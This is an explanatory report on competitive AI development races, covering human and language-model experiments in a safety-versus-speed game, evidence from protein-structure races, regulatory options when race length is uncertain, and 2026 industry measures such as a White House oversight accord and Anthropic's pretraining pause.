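The clearest pattern is that people tended to choose the unsafe option after their rival had, but the size of this tendency is uncertain. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and is just short of statistical significance. That baseline may hide some real copying, because two players who keep copying each other's unsafe choices raise their pair's baseline.

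The finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less secure. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players have just played safe. It is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, the sign reverses, and being further ahead goes with slightly more unsafe play. The coefficient is also slightly positive when the regression uses a single one for position in all circumstances.

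It is hard to tell whether falling behind makes people less careful, partly because unsafe choices move a player ahead, so people who prefer the unsafe option tend to be in the lead. Even if people do become less careful when they fall behind, the reason may not be fear of losing. Only winners face a setback, so a player who is sure to lose earns 1.4 units more per round by being unsafe and takes no risk, and people may have noticed this. Letting losers suffer setbacks too would separate the two explanations.

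Players' first choices seem to predict their later ones a little. The coefficient on the first choice is significant in a simpler regression (0.291) but only marginally significant in the full one. This could mean that an early unsafe move makes later ones more likely, or that some people prefer the unsafe option throughout.

Pham and colleagues refitted the regression to the same data and matched four of its main coefficients to within 0.002. This confirms the arithmetic but is not a new experiment, and Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote the reanalysis. Much about people's choices remains unexplained. In the reanalysis, a statistical model given both players' last moves, the gap between them, the risk level and the round number classified choices with a balanced accuracy of 54 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

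### Can a language model follow the race?

Pham and colleagues then put AI language models in the same game. A model can return a valid choice in every round without understanding the race, so they began with an audit of 41 questions about the rules and the state of play. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model whose weights anyone can download, these questions in several wordings and collected 685 answers.

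| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a round | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The model got the rules right but usually could not apply them as the race went on. A player that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind cannot respond sensibly to falling behind, even if its choices happen to resemble a human's.

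The wording of the game also changed the model's behaviour. When the prompt contained a story about technology companies, Qwen never chose the unsafe option at any level of risk. Under other stories with identical rules, it chose that option up to about a third of the time. Pham and colleagues also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The model's choices varied with the story when P meant safe, but did not vary at all when Q did. In the comprehension test for that version, the model updated the game's state correctly only 12.5 per cent of the time.

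The audit covers only Qwen, whereas the comparison with people uses seven other models, including much more capable ones such as Claude Opus 5. Those models may follow the game much better, but the audit doesn't show whether they do.

### How the models played

Each model raced against a copy of itself. The table shows how often five of the models were unsafe at each level of risk, with the human figures for comparison.

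| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

As the risk rose, the Gemini models acted more safely, people acted only slightly more safely, and the two GPT models hardly changed. Each cell covers only ten races, so small differences mean little.

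Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the level of risk. It was unsafe in nearly every decision at a risk of 10 per cent and in almost none at 90 per cent. Over the first five rounds, an average of 33 per cent of its decisions were unsafe, which implies that it was also safe at 60 per cent if its races were spread evenly across the three levels. That would be the collectively preferred behaviour at every level. Competition normally makes this hard to achieve, but two copies of a model that always decides in the same way will make the same choice, so neither can win by exploiting the other. Races between different models would therefore be a harder test.

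Players with similar average rates of unsafe choices can still behave differently. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 54 per cent of the time and people 56 per cent. But when Pham and colleagues measured which information best predicted a player's next choice, the rival's last move carried 48 per cent of the weight for people and only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied much more. When Pham and colleagues sorted all players' opening rounds into eleven common patterns, they found all eleven among people, while every Claude Opus 5 race fell into one of two.

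Instructions had a larger effect than any feature of the race. Pham and colleagues told some models that they were acting for an executive, whose attitude to risk was set at one of six levels. Changing the executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company uses AI agents to make such decisions, the way it describes its priorities may therefore matter more than the incentives in the race.

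### Races with three to five models

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five copies of GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4-nano. The theory of short races predicts that unsafe play becomes harder to prevent as competitors join. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84 to 87 per cent of the time, which left little room for an increase.

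These races do not isolate the effect of an extra rival. The market stayed at 4 units per round however many companies competed, so five careful companies would each lose 0.2 units per round before the prize. The prompts also became longer with more companies.

The effect of position was no clearer. Without any instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when last. When the prompt described a bold executive, the order reversed, to 63 per cent when leading and 50 per cent when last. As with people, unsafe choices themselves put a player in front, and this matters more when a model is often unsafe.

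### Patent races in the laboratory

Earlier experiments on patent races let players spend money to go faster but gave them no safety precautions to skip. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment*, tested Harris and Vickers's model, in which the leader invests more than the follower. Leaders did not invest more than followers, at least when the followers were not far behind. Tied players invested more near the end, as predicted, but investment tended to rise with progress in general, so the approaching finish may not have been the reason.

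Kassab and Xie studied a race without luck and found a pattern closer to the theory. Leaders' effort averaged about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2, and followers' averaged about 0.9. Progress depended only on the players' investments, so a follower had less reason to hope for a lucky recovery. Neither experiment shows who would skip more tests, because a follower who spends less may still be willing to take risks with safety.

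### Scientists racing to publish

It is hard to measure how careful developers are outside the laboratory, but *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies a field where care can be measured. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, although the runner-up gets some.

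Most of the structures come from X-ray crystallography. Scientists grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and fit a model of the protein's atoms to the resulting pattern. They can improve the result by growing better crystals or by spending longer on the fit. Hill and Stein combined three measures of quality:

- the finest detail visible in the X-ray data;
- how well the model fits data that the scientists set aside while building it;
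- the share of the protein's building blocks that sit at implausible angles.

The archive calculates or checks all three itself, so a team cannot exaggerate them. They measure how well scientists did the work, not how important the protein was.

Hill and Stein studied about 20,400 protein structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They counted a structure as part of a race if a second team had deposited its own version before the first team's became public. About 8 per cent of structures from ordinary laboratories met this test. They estimated how attractive each project had looked by predicting its citations from facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it.

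Promising projects (at the 90th percentile of this scale) were 3.8 percentage points more likely to end in a race than less promising ones (at the 10th), an increase of about 60 per cent. Teams finished the promising projects more than two months sooner, but the projects' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The time saved is only about a tenth of the average 21 months between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure. This period excludes the time spent growing crystals, so the full saving could be larger or smaller.

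### Competition or difficulty?

Important proteins might be harder to work on, which could explain the quality gap. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the protein, the gap shrank only slightly, to about 0.6 standard deviations. When they instead compared projects led by the same scientist, the gap was about 0.5 standard deviations, and the time saved fell to about six weeks and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence for lower quality is therefore stronger than the evidence for faster work.

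A more convincing check uses scientists with less reason to race. Structural-genomics groups receive public money to map a wide variety of proteins, and only about a fifth of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than four fifths of other teams' structures. If quality fell with importance only because important proteins are harder to map, it should fall just as steeply in these groups, but it fell less steeply. The groups may differ from ordinary laboratories in other ways, such as their equipment, but those differences would matter only if they affected important proteins more than others.

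Hill and Stein also surveyed researchers from several fields about hypothetical projects, randomly varying how much competition each project faced. When researchers believed that a project was very competitive, they said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks. People may not act as they say they would, but the random variation rules out that the competitive projects were simply harder.

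Later teams usually replaced the poor protein structures with better ones, but this nearly always required a new experiment, which typically cost about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. It would have been cheaper for the first team to take more care. Unlike a rushed protein structure, some failures of a dangerous technology cannot be undone.

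This is good evidence that competition makes developers less careful, but it does not show that short races are worse than long ones. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists hurry on promising proteins because these attract more rivals, and the fear of being second makes scientists stop sooner. A protein's importance alone gives no reason to hurry, because it raises the whole reward, including the reward for quality. In the formulas of Han and colleagues, however, a larger prize has the same effect as a shorter race, so the promising proteins might look like short races.

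### How to test the length of a race

None of these studies tests whether the balance between safe and unsafe development depends on the length of the race. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, races varied in length only by chance. Players could not know in advance how long their race would last, and the expected length was the same for everyone.

Kassab and Xie varied the distance to the finish. Their 94 participants needed either 16 or 8 points to win the same prize, and each person played both kinds of race. Average effort was higher in the short races, at 1.34 compared with 1.19. Half the participants played the long races first and half the short ones. But in the first half of the sessions, before anyone had switched, effort was 1.30 in short races and 1.35 in long ones. The overall difference comes mainly from people who made less effort in the long races after playing the short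 ones. A test of race length should therefore give each person only one length, or at least compare people's first races.

Players in Kassab and Xie's game also earned no income before the finish. Only the prize mattered at either distance, so even their long race would count as short in the model of Han and colleagues.

A direct test could keep the choices and payoffs of Fernández Domingos and Han's game and vary both the expected number of rounds and the prize. The table gives the model's thresholds for four versions. As in the original game, players add up their earnings and only winners face a setback. The last column compares only two strategies, conditionally safe and always unsafe.

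| Expected rounds | Prize | Prize per round | Safety collectively preferred above | Conditionally safe selected above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 11.1 | 13% | 59% |
| 90 | 1,000 | 11.1 | 13% | 59% |
| 9 | 10 | 1.1 | 39% | 40% |
| 90 | 100 | 1.1 | 39% | 38% |

A maximum risk of 50 per cent would separate the predictions well. With a prize of 100, players would be inside the dilemma zone in a nine-round race and outside it in a 90-round race, where imitation should favour conditionally safe play. The other two versions would show whether length itself matters. If only the prize per round matters, as the model implies, people should behave alike in the first two rows and alike in the last two. If they become safer in the 90-round races even when the prize grows in proportion, something else must be affecting their choices, such as more time to build trust or to retaliate.

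Ninety rounds are feasible, since Kassab and Xie planned for about 80 rounds per session at roughly a minute each. In Fernández Domingos and Han's data, the share of unsafe choices had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points across people. With that much variation, an experiment with 100 people in each version would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. In practice it would need more people, because paired players influence each other.

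The test would also be more informative if some groups played many races against changing opponents and saw what other players earned, because the model's predictions depend on people copying successful players. In other groups, both winners and losers should face setbacks, to show whether people play any more safely in long races when staying half a step behind no longer protects them.

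## Choosing rules when the length of the race is uncertain

Based on their model, Han and colleagues recommend regulating races according to how long they are likely to last, starting with the shortest. In an article for The Conversation, they call short races "AI sprints" and long ones "AI marathons". Sprints need safety rules urgently, because developers that skip precautions finish first. Marathons need such rules less, and strict ones could keep developers from producing useful technology. They conclude that applying one rule to all races would lead to some poor results.

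To follow this advice, a regulator must know roughly how far away the finish is. It also needs estimates of the setback risk and the gain from speed, and Han notes that such data usually don't exist at an early stage. Waiting for the data is also a problem because, as Cimpeanu and colleagues point out, the effects of a technology are hard to predict until people use it widely and hard to control once they do (the *Collingridge dilemma*).

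### The cost of guessing wrong

Suppose a regulator knows everything about a race except its length. The payoffs are those of the standard example, with a prize of 10,000, a setback risk of 40 per cent and a detection probability of 10 per cent. The race will take either 100 steps or a million.

| Length of the race | Earnings per step if all are safe | Earnings per step if all are unsafe | Better for the developers | Loss from the wrong rule |
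|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 51.0 | 46.2 | Safety | 9% |
| 1,000,000 steps | 1.01 | 1.19 | Skipping safety | 16% |

If the regulator treats the short race as long and encourages risk-taking, developers earn 9 per cent less than they could. If it treats the long race as short and requires safety, they earn 16 per cent less. A regulator that considers a given percentage loss equally bad in either race should require safety only if it thinks the chance of a short race is above 62 per cent.

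Counting even small losses to outsiders changes that answer. If each setback also costs outsiders a tenth of what the developer would otherwise have earned, the regulator should require safety when the chance of a short race is above 39 per cent. If outsiders lose a quarter as much as the developer, safety is better in both races, so the regulator no longer needs to know which one it faces. The 16 per cent loss also depends on averaging earnings over steps. Developers that cared about total earnings before the finish would prefer safety in both races.

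A regulator can also correct an overly strict rule more easily than a weak one. A long race leaves time to relax a strict rule, but in a short race the winner may deploy its technology before anyone learns that the rule was too weak. Cimpeanu and colleagues recommend regulation both for short races and for races of unknown length. That seems a sensible default, at least where failures could hurt many people outside the industry.

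### Sanctions and rewards

In a 2021 *PLOS ONE* paper, Han and colleagues studied rewards for developers who take safety precautions and sanctions that slow down those who skip them. In the version that Han summarises, whoever imposes a sanction also loses some speed. Punishing every risk-taker stifled useful innovation when the gain from speed outweighed the risk.

A sanction that slows an offender changes who wins only if it comes early enough. Suppose a careful developer advances one step per round, and an unsafe rival advances 1.5 until a regulator halves its speed to 0.75. In a 100-step race, the careful developer wins only if the sanction starts within the first 33 rounds. In a million-step race, the regulator has about 333,000 rounds. A 50-round investigation is therefore too slow for the short race, but the delay hardly matters in the long one.

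For other speed advantages, the latest round at which halving an offender's speed still works is

W × (2/s − 1).

In a 100-step race, the regulator has 60 rounds to halve an offender's speed if the offender's speed advantage is 1.25. If the advantage is 2 or more, the regulator has no time, because an offender at half speed is still at least as fast as its careful rival. The regulator would then have to stop the offender completely or deny it the prize.

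A careful developer that gives up speed to punish an offender by slowing it down may lose the race to a third developer that stayed out of the dispute, so each careful developer has reason to leave the punishing to someone else. A public agency avoids this problem because it isn't in the race.

Rewards can speed up careful developers, for example by giving them extra computing power. In a short race, the reward has to close almost the whole speed gap with unsafe developers, since a developer that finishes slightly late still loses the prize. If the reward raises a careful developer's speed from 1 to 1.25 while an unsafe one moves at 1.5, the risk above which imitation favours safety falls only from 78 to 72 per cent. If it raises the careful developer's speed to 1.5, skipping safety no longer helps anyone win, and imitation favours safety at almost any risk.

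Subsidies for safety work are more effective in long races. If a government paid the full cost of safety work in the standard example, two careful developers would each earn 52 per step instead of 51 in the 100-step race, but their earnings would roughly double in the million-step race. Taxpayers would bear the cost, which may be fair if they are also the people at risk.

Rewarding careful developers by speeding up their work has a drawback when the danger depends on how far capability is ahead of safety knowledge. The technology arrives sooner, so researchers have less time to learn how to control it.

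### Commitments with penalties

Han suggests voluntary agreements as a way around the missing data. Companies can choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely, and only those that sign and then break it face sanctions. Developers probably know more about their own technology than a regulator does. They can stay out and move fast if the risk is low enough that they would all gain from speed, or sign if they would all gain from safety.

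In a short race, the penalty must be large to deter a developer from breaking its promise. In the 100-step example with a setback risk of 40 per cent, a developer that breaks its promise while its rival keeps its own earns 91 per step on average, compared with 51 if it also keeps its promise. A setback would take everything the developer had earned, so suppose it can pay a fine only if it avoids one. If regulators catch every offender, the fine must exceed about 4,500, or 45 per cent of the prize. If they catch only half, it must exceed about 9,000.

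In the million-step race, a fine worth a third of a careful developer's total earnings would be enough if it were certain to be imposed. But at this level of risk, two developers would earn more per step by both skipping safety, so they would have no reason to sign. The freedom to opt out therefore prevents the over-regulation that concerns Han and colleagues.

The same freedom can make the agreement fail in a short race. A developer that signs while its rival stays out loses the prize and earns only 0.84 per step, so it should sign only on condition that its rivals do too. The arrangement also gives outsiders no say. When a setback would hurt many of them, developers may all prefer to stay out of an agreement that would benefit society.

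### Targeting the best-connected developers

A regulator could instead concentrate on a few influential developers. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated this by making the best-connected developers in a network always act safely, one after another, while the others kept copying whoever earned more.

In 100-step races with a 50 per cent risk of a setback, developers would be better off if they all played safe. Converting the best-connected developers to safe development sharply reduced unsafe development among the rest. When the risk was 10 per cent and developers gained from speed, unsafe development fell much more gradually. So if a regulator knows that a race is short but is unsure about the risk, targeting the best-connected developers may do a lot of good and is unlikely to do much harm.

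However, it is a poor hedge against uncertainty about length, because in a long race a single permanently safe developer can stop useful risk-taking (see the section on long races). Cimpeanu and colleagues expect that conditional strategies, which they left out, could soften this effect.

The method also requires converting enough developers in the short race. Below a certain number, it did not produce the effect, even when Cimpeanu and colleagues gave the converted developers extra money or speed. The method also depends on well-connected developers earning more because they compete in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of rivals, the results looked much like those in a population without well-connected members.

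This makes targeting a doubtful fit for the most advanced AI. A handful of companies build these systems, and each competes with all the others, so none is much better connected than the rest. Targeting may better suit the wider market, where thousands of firms build products and some compete in many areas.

### Which kind of race is frontier AI?

The model classifies a race by comparing the prize per step with the income per step. Multiplying both by the number of steps gives an equivalent test that is easier to apply. It compares the prize with the total the market will pay all the developers before the finish if they work at safe speed. This test doesn't depend on whether a "step" means a week's work or a whole new model.

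In the standard example with two developers, the prize dominates when it is worth more than about six times this total income. When the prize is worth less than about 27 per cent of that income, developers become more careful than they would jointly prefer. Between those points, both the prize and the income matter.

Company valuations give a rough idea of the prize. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking funds at about $1.4 trillion. If only one company can win, each valuation is discounted by that company's chance of winning, so their sum of $3.4 trillion is a better guide to the prize than either alone. The sum is still crude because it includes the value of ordinary sales and leaves out other contestants such as Google.

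The table shows how much the whole industry would have to earn each year for a race with a $3.4 trillion prize to count as short or long. The other proportions are the same as in the standard example.

| Years to the finish at safe speed | The prize dominates if yearly income is below | Developers are too careful if yearly income is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $570 billion | $12.6 trillion |
| 3 | $190 billion | $4.2 trillion |
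| 10 | $57 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| 30 | $19 billion | $420 billion |

If the finish is three years away, the advice for long races applies only if the industry earns more each year than the two companies are worth together. So a race that ends within a few years is either short or between short and long. Revenue also overstates income for companies that spend heavily on computing, since the model subtracts only the cost of safety work, and this makes a short race more likely.

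If the finish is 30 years away, the industry could plausibly earn enough for the race to be long. With growth, it could earn that much far sooner. If yearly income started at $100 billion and doubled every year, the total would pass $12.6 trillion in the seventh year. But the expected prize would probably have grown too, so the race might still not be long.

### How fast the finish is approaching

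In the race model, faster progress shortens a race because it leaves developers less time to earn money before the finish. The most striking recent evidence concerns *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining *loss* measures how badly the language model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published on the website of the model evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed loss figures that OpenAI had released for 13 of its models, all tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

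The jump may be partly a one-off. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent rate should fall once OpenAI has caught up, and extrapolating from it would be a mistake.

Broader measures of capability do not show the same jump. METR hypothesized in December that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In April, however, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Progress therefore seems likely to have accelerated, but a sevenfold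 acceleration is much less certain.

AI may also be shortening the race by speeding up AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from a METR assessment of Anthropic that AI already speeds up this research more than he had expected, and that full automation of it is nearer than he had thought. He considers the same evidence only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating after full automation.

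### What counts as winning

These measures of progress help only if one knows where the race ends. Developers might be racing to release the best model of the season, to automate AI research or to dominate the market for decades, and these races differ in length.

The race to release the next model lasts only a few months, and the winner gains a temporary advantage. If a new model gives its developer an extra 30 per cent of the market for as long as the model took to build, the prize is worth 30 per cent of the income earned during the race. In the standard example, safety then becomes collectively preferred at a setback risk of 44 per cent, and imitation favours conditionally safe play above 46 per cent. These thresholds are so close that there is hardly any dilemma in either direction, even though the race is short.

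The article in The Conversation advises regulators to give priority to races that will end soonest, but the end date alone can mislead them. A ten-year race for lasting control of an industry may give competitors much more reason to cut corners than a race for a small prize that ends next month.

Frontier AI looks like a short race if the first company to automate AI research gains a lead that nobody can close, because the prize is then enormous and the finish may be near. If rivals catch up within months, as they have with many past models, automating AI research is only one more stage in a longer race. A contest for market dominance may have no finish line, in which case companies compete mostly for the income they earn along the way.

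A company can be in all of these races at once with a single model. The Conversation describes hundreds of separate AI races, from marketing software to military hardware. Giving each race its own rule works for specialised products. For a general-purpose model, the race with the most dangerous failures should probably determine how much care the developer must take, because the developer cannot skip a test for one purpose and run it for another.

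### What companies have done about speed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Gan describes it, each company is to have four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
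- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu, while Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start". Its text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law.

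Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed, so in his model it does not slow the race. It could still reduce risk if the audits led companies to do more safety work. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the labs respond by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. But the accord does not require any particular amount of safety work, so this reduction is a possible effect of the audits rather than an expected one.

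Anthropic has gone further and slowed down voluntarily, as it announced on 30 November. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

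The delay looks much smaller when measured by how long it postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median of two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so much of the lost progress is only postponed from one training run to the next.

Repeated short waits would cause a longer delay. As an experiment, Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for AI research. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the first delay would be about two months and the second three and a half to five months. The delays add up because the wait applies to every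 new model, and each model would otherwise have been helping to build the next.

In Gan's model, a six-week delay also reduces a developer's chance of winning only slightly. If a lab finished six weeks behind two otherwise equal rivals, its chance would fall from 33.3 to 31.1 per cent. If the delay moved its finish by only three days, its chance would be 33.2 per cent. A company that expects customers to stay with whoever releases a model first could lose much more, which may be why Amodei considers the delay substantial.

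### The case for a common rule

Restraint by one lab reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than the same restraint by all of them. In Gan's central case, if one of three labs cuts its research share from 50 to 5 per cent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 65 per cent, but if all three do, it falls to 40 per cent. The labs would not keep a promise to make this cut without enforcement, because any of them could gain by speeding up again.

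Amodei (2026) is more hopeful about setting an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they gave this reason to the companies they had turned down, those companies became more interested in the practice. This could spread practices that help with recruitment or sales, but it seems less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress. Amodei himself now proposes legislation, including a speed limit and government powers to block dangerous models.

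A rule shared by several companies has to be based on something they can measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt shared limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a given milestone. Such a rule has an advantage when nobody knows how long the race will be, because it tightens as capability advances instead of on a fixed date.

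Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of Anthropic but notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which slows progress without first requiring agreement on how dangerous a given model is.

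A purely domestic rule doesn't bind foreign developers. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the rule delayed American companies by longer than that, it could give the lead to foreign developers. He opposes a complete pause partly for this reason. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, then resume slowly if the talks failed.

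### Would a common rule protect incumbents?

Fudenberg and Koh report that critics of pacing warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Gan's model gives this worry some support. Its common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, so the labs would want it even if it benefited no one else. If every lab obeys, their order also stays the same, which favours the leader. A newcomer limited to the same research share as the leader would have little chance of catching up.

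Agreements between rivals are already suspect under competition law. Under the accord, companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that this may raise antitrust concerns. He suggests distinguishing standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. The distinction is imperfect, because companies that agree to improve their products more slowly are also competing less. Customers might get more computing power in the meantime, but Gan's model has no prices, so it cannot show whether they would be better off.

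The objection is strongest in a long race, where customers may live with weak competition for decades. A common rule is also less urgent there, because developers have less reason to cut corners. The objection is weaker in a short race for a dangerous technology, because a newcomer has little time to catch up anyway and one more contestant may add to the danger.

A rule can also slow the leaders without preventing other firms from catching up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while only the leader or firms tied for the lead hold back. The follower adds no danger, because the hazard depends on the most advanced system. A regulator could copy this by exempting developers well behind the frontier and having a public agency, not the leading companies, decide who qualifies. The agency would need to inspect unreleased models,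 because a developer that appears to be behind might be using a more advanced system privately.
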